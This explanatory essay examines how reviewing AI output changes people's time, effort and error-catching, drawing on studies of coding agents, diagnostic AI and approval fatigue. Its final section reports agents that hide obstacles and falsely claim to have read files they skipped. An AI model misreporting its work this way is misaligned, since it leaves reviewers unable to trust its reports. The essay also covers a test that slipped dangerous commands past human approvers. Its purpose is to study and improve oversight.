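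AI can also add a task instead of removing one. Gong and colleagues describe a system that alerted staff in a children's emergency department to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Workload ratings rose from 43 to 57, as staff had to respond to the alerts and still examine their patients. In a study of AI for reading prostate scans, radiologists took longer with AI, 23.1 minutes instead of 15.7, but workload ratings did not significantly change.

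A draft can therefore reduce effort without saving time, or save time but make the remaining work more demanding. The evidence is better for the first case. The second is most likely when the draft replaces routine typing and leaves the difficult decisions. For example, a translator with a good machine translation of a contract might finish in half the time but spend nearly all of it checking for errors such as a missing "not".

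## Why time measures miss the effort of review

If a translator finishes a contract in half a day instead of a full day, her time sheet shows half a day saved, however hard she worked. The usual calculations of time savings also leave out effort.

### The GDPval formula

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more careful calculations of time saved. It uses a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, AI models attempted them, and other experts compared the results with a professional's version, with neither labeled.

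The researchers then imagined a professional who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

- M is the time the model takes.
- R is the time the professional takes to review its work.
- H is the time the job takes by hand.
- w is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's version. It stands in for the chance that the professional accepts the work.

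On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do the job (H), and reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes (R). GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about four and a half minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so its expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it made the job only 1.12 times as fast once review and redoing were counted. The older GPT-4o alone was 327 times as fast as a professional, but it won so rarely that using it made the job slower.

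Better models raise the win rate w, which reduces the time spent redoing work but doesn't change the review time R. Even if experts had preferred GPT-5's version every time, the job would still have taken about 114 minutes, and most of that would have been review. Any further saving would have to come from reviewing faster.

This formula improves on the many estimates of time savings that ignore review, but it adds R to H, so a minute of review counts the same as a minute of production. The researchers' cost estimates also price both at the median wage for the occupation. They assign the same value to a minute an analyst spends working out whether a sales column includes businesses as to a minute spent pasting in last quarter's boilerplate.

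The formula also holds only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Suppose she glances at GPT-5's work for ten minutes and accepts all of it. She never redoes anything, so the job takes under 15 minutes and she appears to work nearly 28 times as fast as by hand. Careless review therefore appears to save the most time. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the consequences of such mistakes.

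Some of the simplifications make AI look worse than it is. In the formula, the professional redoes the whole task whenever experts preferred the human version, even though the experts most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker. The formula also leaves out the review that a person's work would normally get.

### A shorter job that takes more effort

Intensity is easy to add to the formula. If i_R is the intensity of reviewing and i_H the intensity of working by hand, and waiting for the model takes no effort, then:

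Expected effort = R × i_R + (1 − w)H × i_H

Suppose a job takes an analyst 60 minutes by hand at an intensity of 4 out of 10. With AI, she reviews a draft for 30 minutes at an intensity of 7, and there is a 30% chance that she has to redo the job. The time the model takes is short enough to ignore.

| | Expected minutes | Intensity | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Reviewing the draft | 30 | 7 | 210 |
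| Possible redoing (30% of 60 minutes) | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Total with AI | 48 | | 282 |

Her time falls by 20%, but her effort rises by 17.5%. She would break even at a review intensity of 5.6, because 30 × 5.6 + 72 = 240. In general, AI saves effort only if i_R ÷ i_H is less than wH ÷ R. Here that limit is 0.7 × 60 ÷ 30, or 1.4, so the effort saving disappears once review is 40% more intense than working by hand.

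The 48 minutes in this example is an average of two outcomes. Seven times out of ten, she accepts the draft after 30 minutes and 210 units of effort, which is less than the job takes by hand. The other three times, she reviews the draft and then does the job by hand, which takes 90 minutes and 450 units in total. All the extra effort comes from those failed drafts. If fewer than one draft in eight failed, AI would save her effort on average, even at a review intensity of 7.

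The same limit for GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks is about 1.45, so review would have to be about 1.45 times as intense as production to cancel the benefit. If a model won 90% of its comparisons and review took as long as before, the limit would be above 3. Intense review is therefore most likely to cancel the time saved when a model fails often or its work takes a long time to check.

These figures are rough, like any total built from ratings. Suppose the analyst's 7 is accurate but her 4 should have been a 5. She would still have ranked the two kinds of work in the same order, but working by hand and working with AI would each come to 300 units, and the increase would disappear. The sum illustrates how a job can get shorter and take more effort, but it can't show whether a particular job did.

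### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of AI coding tools, which is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

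Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings of some tasks showed that developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. Those shares don't show how demanding the review was. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used.

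If AI did make the work easier, measuring only time captured the slowdown but not the reduced effort. The researchers considered this explanation, but they didn't measure effort and had only mixed comments as evidence.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools, and reported the results in Becker, Rush and colleagues' (2026) *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate clearly shows a saving.

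METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI would help most. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

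Developers may feel this reluctance because AI saves them time, even if it doesn't save them effort. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is both slower and more tiring, so the comparison fits saving time as well as it fits saving effort.

### Several agents at once

Some developers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR concluded that their time records were unreliable.

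Suppose the analyst starts three agents on three reports at nine o'clock and moves between them until all three are finished at eleven. If she logs each report from start to finish, she records six hours of work in two hours. If she divides the two hours evenly, each report gets 40 minutes, although one may have needed 90 minutes of her attention and the others 15 each. Every time she switches, she also has to remember what the next report is for and what she has already checked, which takes time and effort that don't belong to any one report.

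Researchers can avoid some of this by counting only active human time. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave each participant eight hours of active time to make an AI training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

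Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the jobs they dreaded doing without AI. Time spent waiting for the model didn't count against the budget. But the speed-up would be 1.8 whether people found those 4.4 hours relaxing or exhausting.

### Work passed to colleagues

Estimates of time saved usually cover only one person's time. If a programmer saves an hour by having AI write a change, but two colleagues each spend 25 minutes longer reviewing it, the team saves ten minutes. Epoch AI's estimates for Codex engineers have this limit because they include one engineer's hands-on hours and leave out delays for code review.

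Open-source software projects are a good place to study the effort of review, because anyone can propose a change but only a few trusted maintainers can accept it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub introduced its coding assistant Copilot in 2021. They compared projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with those in other languages.

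The least active contributors made 43.5% more code changes. The most experienced contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own. Someone who measured only the least active contributors' output would have seen a large gain. However, it isn't clear that 6.5% more reviewing can explain a 19% fall in other work. Copilot in 2021 was also far weaker than today's agents.

Giving maintainers an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce their work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted one from GitHub in 2025. Pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from human contributors got through review faster, but the total number of pull requests rose sharply, and so did the maintainers' workload. Pull requests from automated accounts took longer to get through. Most of those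 accounts followed fixed rules rather than using AI, so the delay isn't evidence about AI-written code.

In January 2026, the open-source project cURL, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving a large number of low-quality, AI-generated reports. Someone can send such a report in very little time, but a maintainer has to investigate it before dismissing it.

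*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer wanted AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. The company did not reach that target until the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

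| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

None of this affected the number the company had chosen to measure. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But reading all the changes as carefully as before would have taken much more time, especially since the typical AI-written change was longer.

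For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Some of those surveyed answered questions about how review had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. Overly large changes had become more common according to 60% and rarer according to 13%. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common according to 49% and rarer according to 26%. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the survey respondents asked about mental effort, 56% felt more drained by code review than before and 24% disagreed.

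Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Among reviewers who used AI themselves, 68% said it made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Yet they did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, which can keep growing even as each review takes less time.

The extra work depends on what the author has already done. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and found that they did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The paper calls the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". If the analyst's AI draft comes with a link to each source and a note on each assumption,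 her colleague has much less to reconstruct.

Studies differ on how this extra work appears in records. Zhong et al., cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues followed, AI-written changes took no more rounds, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Some of that extra time may have passed while nobody was looking at the change.

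### Work put off until later

Time studies also miss any work done after they stop measuring. In METR's first trial, developers counted the time they spent fixing a change after a colleague had reviewed it. These fixes took an average of 15 minutes when AI was allowed and 9 when it wasn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A study that measured only the time to a first draft would have missed this work.

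Some of the effort comes after everyone has approved the work. In Newman and colleagues' interviews, one developer described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way people usually viewed their email. The team noticed only after accepting the change. The repair became a separate task, so the record of any time saved on the original fix left out the time spent on the repair.

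*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Compared with similar projects that didn't adopt it, they added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and the code became 41% more complex, and both increases outlasted the gain. The researchers estimated that these problems slowed later work. A study that covered only the first month would have found a large gain and missed most of the harm.

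These projects chose to adopt Cursor, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The tools were also much weaker than current ones. In the more recent company study, He and colleagues found no such sign of delayed problems, and the share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly. Counting undone changes can miss code that works but is hard to maintain, so it is better at ruling out a sudden collapse in quality than a slow decline.

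The preprint *AI Debt* (2026) compares skipping checks to taking out a loan, with the later repair work as the principal. Unlike most borrowers, though, the person who saves the time often leaves the repair to someone else. A lawyer who files an unchecked AI-written brief leaves a judge's staff to look for cases that don't exist. The preprint therefore argues for measuring savings across a whole workflow. That is sensible but difficult, because someone has to trace a repair in June to a shortcut in March.

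### The case for measuring time

Despite these problems, time is often the best measure available. It is easy to collect because many systems already record when people open, edit and approve work, so nobody has to fill in a form or press a button each time a device vibrates. Times are also easier to compare between people than effort ratings. Forty-eight minutes is 20% less than sixty whoever is working, but one analyst may give a 7 to the same effort that another rates as a 5.

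Measuring time can also correct people's impressions. Without recorded hours, the developers' own reports would have made METR's first trial look like a clear success. Time spent on tasks chosen in advance is also harder to inflate than a count of output, because AI can write longer code or split one change into three without getting more done. It still misses some things, such as which tasks people take on. In a survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately because people may use AI for quick extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

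Large time savings usually mean less effort too. If time falls by 20%, the work has to become only 25% more intense for total effort to stay the same. If time falls by half, the intensity has to double, and if it falls by 80%, the intensity has to rise fivefold. An analyst who rates her ordinary work at 4 out of 10 can't rate anything above 10, so by her ratings, any job shortened by more than 60% must take less total effort. In the programming experiment by Bergh and colleagues, students with ChatGPT took about a third less time, and their effort ratings also fell.

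Small changes in time are much less informative about effort. In Yu and colleagues' study of 1,237 people, AI reduced effort without changing the average time. In the example above, AI raised effort while saving twelve minutes.

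## How load affects the errors reviewers catch

In 2025, Google researchers tested a setup in which an AI system interviews patients and a physician reviews its conclusions before the patient hears them. Reviewing took less time than a consultation, but the physicians' edits made the AI's diagnosis worse more often than better. The study can't show whether mental overload was the cause.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

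In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hired actors to play patients in 60 invented cases. The actors chatted by text with AMIE, a medical AI system that could ask questions but not give medical advice. AMIE then wrote a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

An experienced primary care physician read all this alongside the transcript, edited it, and decided whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same rules. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether AMIE or a person had written each note.

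Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than overseeing the human clinicians, probably because AMIE wrote much longer notes.

Vedadi and colleagues suspected that the long notes also raised cognitive load, but they didn't measure load during the reviews. Seven of the overseers later filled in a modified NASA-TLX from memory. They found editing mentally demanding, often because they felt each note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. Nobody rated an ordinary consultation, so the answers don't show whether editing was harder. With a 40% saving in time, oversight would have to be more than about 1.67 times as intense per minute as a consultation to take more effort in total.

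Other physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after the edits. The edits improved 4 of AMIE's 60 diagnoses (6.7%), made 13 worse (21.7%) and left 43 about as good as before. Edits helped more often when a person had written the first version, improving 20% of diagnoses by early-career physicians and 16.7% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters also judged that the overseers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

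The study didn't compare physicians under heavy and light load, so these figures can't show whether a heavy load made them miss errors or edit less well. AMIE's most likely diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, which left little to improve.

Some of the apparent damage may also be a statistical effect called regression toward the mean. AMIE's diagnoses started with the highest ratings. Because every rating involves some luck, diagnoses that score very highly the first time tend to score a little lower the second time, even if they haven't changed.

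The overseers were also new to the arrangement and had no special training in it. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they didn't always know whether to imagine an emergency department or a family practice. A rater who imagined a different setting than the overseer had could reasonably have disagreed with a sensible edit.

The overseers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up care. But the results give reason to doubt that a physician's approval makes an AI diagnosis more accurate.

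### How load builds over a day

The physicians in this study reviewed separate test cases, whereas someone who reviews AI output for a living does one review right after another and starts each with whatever attention she has left.

Suppose a market report involves about twenty hard decisions. When the analyst wrote two reports in a six-hour day, she faced forty decisions, or one every nine minutes, with charts to format in between. If she now reviews six AI drafts in the same six hours, she has 120 decisions to make or check, or one every three minutes. She may also have to interrupt one review to answer a question from the agent working on another report.

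Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, saw something similar during eight months of observation at a 200-person technology company. In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye said that employees took on work that someone else would once have done, or that no one would have done. They sent prompts at lunch or just before meetings, when they used to pause. Some kept several agents running while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

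Employees often found individual sessions with AI exciting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. If that pattern is common, a questionnaire after each task could miss a load that people notice only by evening. Ye warned that constant switching and too little recovery can lead to errors, but the study relied on observation and more than 40 interviews at one company, and it didn't count errors.

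*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, reports a larger survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to the technology news site ITPro, workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs required little.

The results are self-reported, and the survey can't show that oversight caused the difference. Companies may give the most AI systems to people whose jobs were already demanding. The percentages are also hard to interpret. If they compare average ratings, their size depends on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4 is 14% higher than an average of 3.5. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, those averages would be 3 and 2.5, a 20% difference.

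BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the article ends with lessons for business leaders, including one about redesigning jobs, the kind of work consultancies sell.

The name "brain fry" comes from another question in the survey, which defined it as fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's "cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. Because the definition included a cause, anyone who said yes was also agreeing with BCG's explanation of why they were tired.

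Axios reports that using AI to replace routine or repetitive work can reduce brain fry, which seems to conflict with the idea, mentioned earlier, that routine tasks give the brain a rest. Routine tasks may be less restful than psychologists suppose, or people who hand over only routine work may have less AI output to check.

In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way. That is plausible, but people counting their own mistakes leave out the errors they miss as reviewers.

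Students describe similar strain. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (Miranda, Parreño and Rivera, 2026) analyzed open-ended answers from 1,054 university students in the Philippines. Some were exhausted by checking many outputs, or had to reread because the AI gave different answers. Others said they asked AI before trying to think. The answers suggest that the same tools can lead people to check excessively and to skip thinking for themselves. They can't show how common either problem is, because the researchers invited complaints, for example by asking how AI had "negatively affected" students' learning habits.

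Employers can make the load worse. The 21 interviews in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* took place at a large Danish company that had been promoting AI for a year. Staff compared their own use of AI with the company's "AI maturity model". The researchers found that this pressure and expectations of greater efficiency intensified the strain, even though few interviewees opposed AI. They recommend that employers treat verification as legitimate work. If the analyst has a target of six reports a day and gets no credit for checking, the easiest way to meet the target is to check less.

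### Skimming and routine approval

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers work with Cline, a coding agent. They asked the agent for a script that would find a spreadsheet with a "dashboard" sheet and copy some of its columns into a new file.

At first, the engineers paid close attention. They worked out what the request meant, and most went back through the conversation to read the agent's plan. Once the agent started writing and running code, text filled the screen and their attention dropped. Two looked around the room. When the agent had finished, they mostly checked whether the new spreadsheet looked right rather than reading the code. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

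The study had only four people and no planted errors, so it can't show how often such checking fails. Starting with the spreadsheet was sensible, because checking it took much less effort than reading the code and tested what the engineers wanted. One of them found a fault that way and told the agent to fix it. But the check covered only the files in that folder, so it wouldn't reveal whether the script would fail on a folder with two dashboard sheets.

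Tiredness probably contributed little to the drop in attention, since the engineers did only one task. They seem to have stopped reading because there was too much text and a quicker check was available.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

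A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which shows they are willing to disagree with it. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate for plans and the approval rate for commands don't measure the same thing.

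An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace most of these requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the automated check missed.

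Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but there are two other possible explanations. People who see 50 harmless requests learn to expect harmless ones, which could make them less ready to object even when alert, as in the experiments on rare targets. Or the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

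It matters which explanation is right, because a break would help a tired reviewer but wouldn't change what she had learned to expect. Researchers could test this by giving some people a rest after 50 requests and seeing whether they caught more dangerous commands than people who carried on.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let almost anything through. These users decided beforehand not to review, which is different from becoming worse at reviewing during a session.

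### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias can also affect people who do look at what they approve. It can lead them to miss a problem the system didn't flag, or to accept a wrong suggestion. The analyst makes the first kind of error if she doesn't notice that a draft leaves out a competitor, and the second if she accepts the figure of 52,000 heat pumps.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. Each time, they did half of the images under a time limit.

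The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm done by the time limit. But some experts who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These reversals occurred at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other areas of medicine. Time pressure did not make them more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts relied more on the AI.

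Researchers often measure this kind of reliance as the "weight of advice":

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and that it counted for more under time pressure.

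Giving an adviser's estimate about half the weight is usually sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and has judged independently. Giving bad advice as much weight as good advice is a problem. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts who judge the same image two weeks apart sometimes give different answers even without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A person with no time to check a suggestion may accept it, or may find it quicker to ignore the system.

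In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work people had to do after rejecting a figure. In a task much like the analyst's, 2,784 people checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong figures.

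Some reviewers may have known that a figure was wrong and accepted it anyway to avoid the extra work. The number of missed errors would then partly measure how inconvenient it was to report them. An employer who wants an analyst to report errors could let her send back a doubtful figure with one click instead of making her redo the calculation.

People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors in this experiment, and attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A bonus for accurate work had no consistent effect. Skepticism does not always help, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets switched to an incorrect AI answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

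Many experiments on automation bias use people who know little about the subject and have no stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all had experts do tasks that fitted their own work. In other studies that used experts this way and did find the bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks and so rewards finishing quickly.

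This is a good reason not to apply Beck and colleagues' results, or those of Anthropic's testers, directly to a professional reviewing work in her own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but expertise doesn't remove the bias, since all of their participants were trained experts.

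### Does more effort make better oversight?

When people miss errors because they check too little, asking them to try harder can help, but a higher load doesn't always bring better results. In the experiment by Tang et al. described earlier, programmers who knew that AI had written the code worked harder and did better. The students who read code with a chatbot also had a higher load, but they understood the code no better.

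The physicians who oversaw AMIE put a good deal of effort into changes that had little to do with the diagnosis. Many of their edits shortened its notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its list of possible diagnoses. This may have made the notes easier to read, but it also removed information another physician would need to check the diagnosis. After the edits, raters were less likely to consider AMIE's case records sufficient for the patient's later care.

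The analyst could make the same mistake by spending forty minutes smoothing the sentences in her market report and never opening the sales spreadsheet. Her NASA-TLX score and the number of logged edits would both be high, but the wrong figure would still be in the report.

Extra effort can also make a reviewer doubt correct work. Suppose an analyst reviews a draft with 200 figures, 10 of them wrong, and makes corrections from her own judgment without opening the sources. Ordinarily, she catches 60% of the wrong figures and mistakenly changes 1% of the correct ones. When her manager tells her to be stricter, she catches 80% of the wrong figures but changes 5% of the correct ones.

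| | Wrong figures fixed | Correct figures spoiled | Errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary review | 6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Stricter review | 8 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

The stricter review catches more errors but leaves the report worse than no review would. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's sensitivity, or her ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones, is about 2.5 in both reviews. She is only more willing to change figures. Being stricter would have helped if half the figures in the draft had been wrong, but a good draft has many more correct figures for her to change by mistake.

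This may partly explain why edits helped AMIE's diagnoses less than those of the human clinicians, although the study can't confirm it. The physicians had the transcript, but no test result or later appointment to settle a doubtful diagnosis.

The analyst can settle a doubt by opening the spreadsheet. If she does this whenever a figure looks suspicious, a false alarm takes a minute and does no harm. Extra effort is therefore most useful when reviewers use it to look at evidence they haven't yet seen. Rereading the same paragraph is just as tiring, and the 52,000 will still look as plausible as before.

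It may also help to spend more of that effort early. The engineers who used Cline concentrated hardest on the plan, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan is short, and it's easy to change because no work depends on it yet. But reviewers still need to check the result after approving a plan. The analyst could approve a good plan to compare household heat pump sales over two years, and the AI system could still take the second year's figure from the wrong column.

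## How an AI system's behaviour changes the work of reviewing it

An AI system can make the same piece of work easy or hard to check. Suppose it finishes the analyst's market report and sends her the draft with a short cover note. The note affects where she starts checking and how much she can safely skip. Here are two notes about the same draft.

| | Poor note | Good note |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "The market report is complete and ready to send." | "The draft is complete except for the price comparison on page 9." |
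| Main figure | "Household heat pump sales rose 30%. I confirmed this in the sales spreadsheet." | "Household heat pump sales rose 30%, from 40,000 (column C, 'Households') to 52,000 (column F, 'Households and businesses')." |
| Obstacles | (nothing) | "I couldn't open the competitor price file, so page 9 uses last year's prices." |
| Uncertainty | "Some figures may contain inaccuracies." | "I inferred from the timing that the subsidy caused the rise. I found no source for it." |
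| Coverage | "I carefully reviewed all the sources." | "I read 11 of the 14 source files. I didn't open the three regional surveys." |
| Decision needed | (nothing) | "Do you want to send page 9 with old prices or wait for the file?" |

The draft contains the wrong heat pump figure in both cases, and the AI system hasn't detected the error. But the good note puts the two column headings next to each other, so the analyst can see within seconds that they don't match. After reading the poor note, she would probably think the figure was safe to use.

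The good note takes longer to read, but it gives her a short list of things to do. With the poor note, she would have to go through all 14 source files to find out that the system had skipped three.

### Length and the size of each change

A long draft gives the reviewer more to read, and she has to work out which parts matter. If a forecast depends on three figures, a system that lists those figures first saves her from searching twenty pages for them.

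In an experiment on AI plans, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people review five AI drafts and rate the workload of each task. The task with a 45-word draft and a 22-word source had the lowest rating. The others had drafts of 118 to 651 words and much longer sources. Among those, a 521-word analysis of product reviews was significantly more demanding than a 118-word news summary, but a 651-word essay was not. Workload probably depends on both the length of the draft and what the reviewer has to do with it. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the tasks and the sources differed as well.

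Cutting text can make it less useful. The physicians who oversaw the diagnostic AI shortened its long notes partly by deleting its reasons, which another physician would have needed. It is better to keep the main text short and put the evidence one click away.

The size of each change also matters, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. If a change has n parts and any part could affect any other, the reviewer has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to think about. Five parts make 10 pairs, and twenty parts make 190. If those twenty parts were split into four separate changes of five parts each, there would be only 40 pairs in total.

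Most pairs don't interact in practice, so the real difference is smaller. Splitting a change helps only if the pieces are independent. If the AI system updates the sales table in one change and the forecast that depends on it in another, the analyst still has to consider them together, and she may now forget to.

### Failures the system doesn't mention

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) points out that the models scored about the same as their predecessor on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

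If the system reports that it couldn't open the price file, the analyst has one problem to deal with. If it uses last year's prices without reporting it, she has to suspect every table, because the tables with old prices look like all the others. Once she has found one such omission, she can't assume the rest of the work is sound just because the system reported no problems with it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, measured how often agents misreport what they reviewed. They asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

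An agent's silence about skipped files is therefore very weak evidence that it skipped none. Out of 100 such runs, about 67 would be incomplete, and in about 54 of those the agent wouldn't say so. The other 33 would be complete. So the agent would mention no skipped files in about 87 runs, and 54 of those, or about 62%, would have a gap. If agents always reported their gaps, that figure would be zero, and the user wouldn't need to check the files the agent didn't mention.

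The agent missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where it overclaimed as in runs where it opened every file. Some of that difference could come from harder collections, where the agent might skip more files and also miss more defects, but an agent can only find a defect in an unopened file by luck.

Software can do this check instead of a person, by comparing the list of files with the log and reporting which ones the agent opened. That would show the analyst that three surveys went unread, though it wouldn't show whether the agent understood the other eleven.

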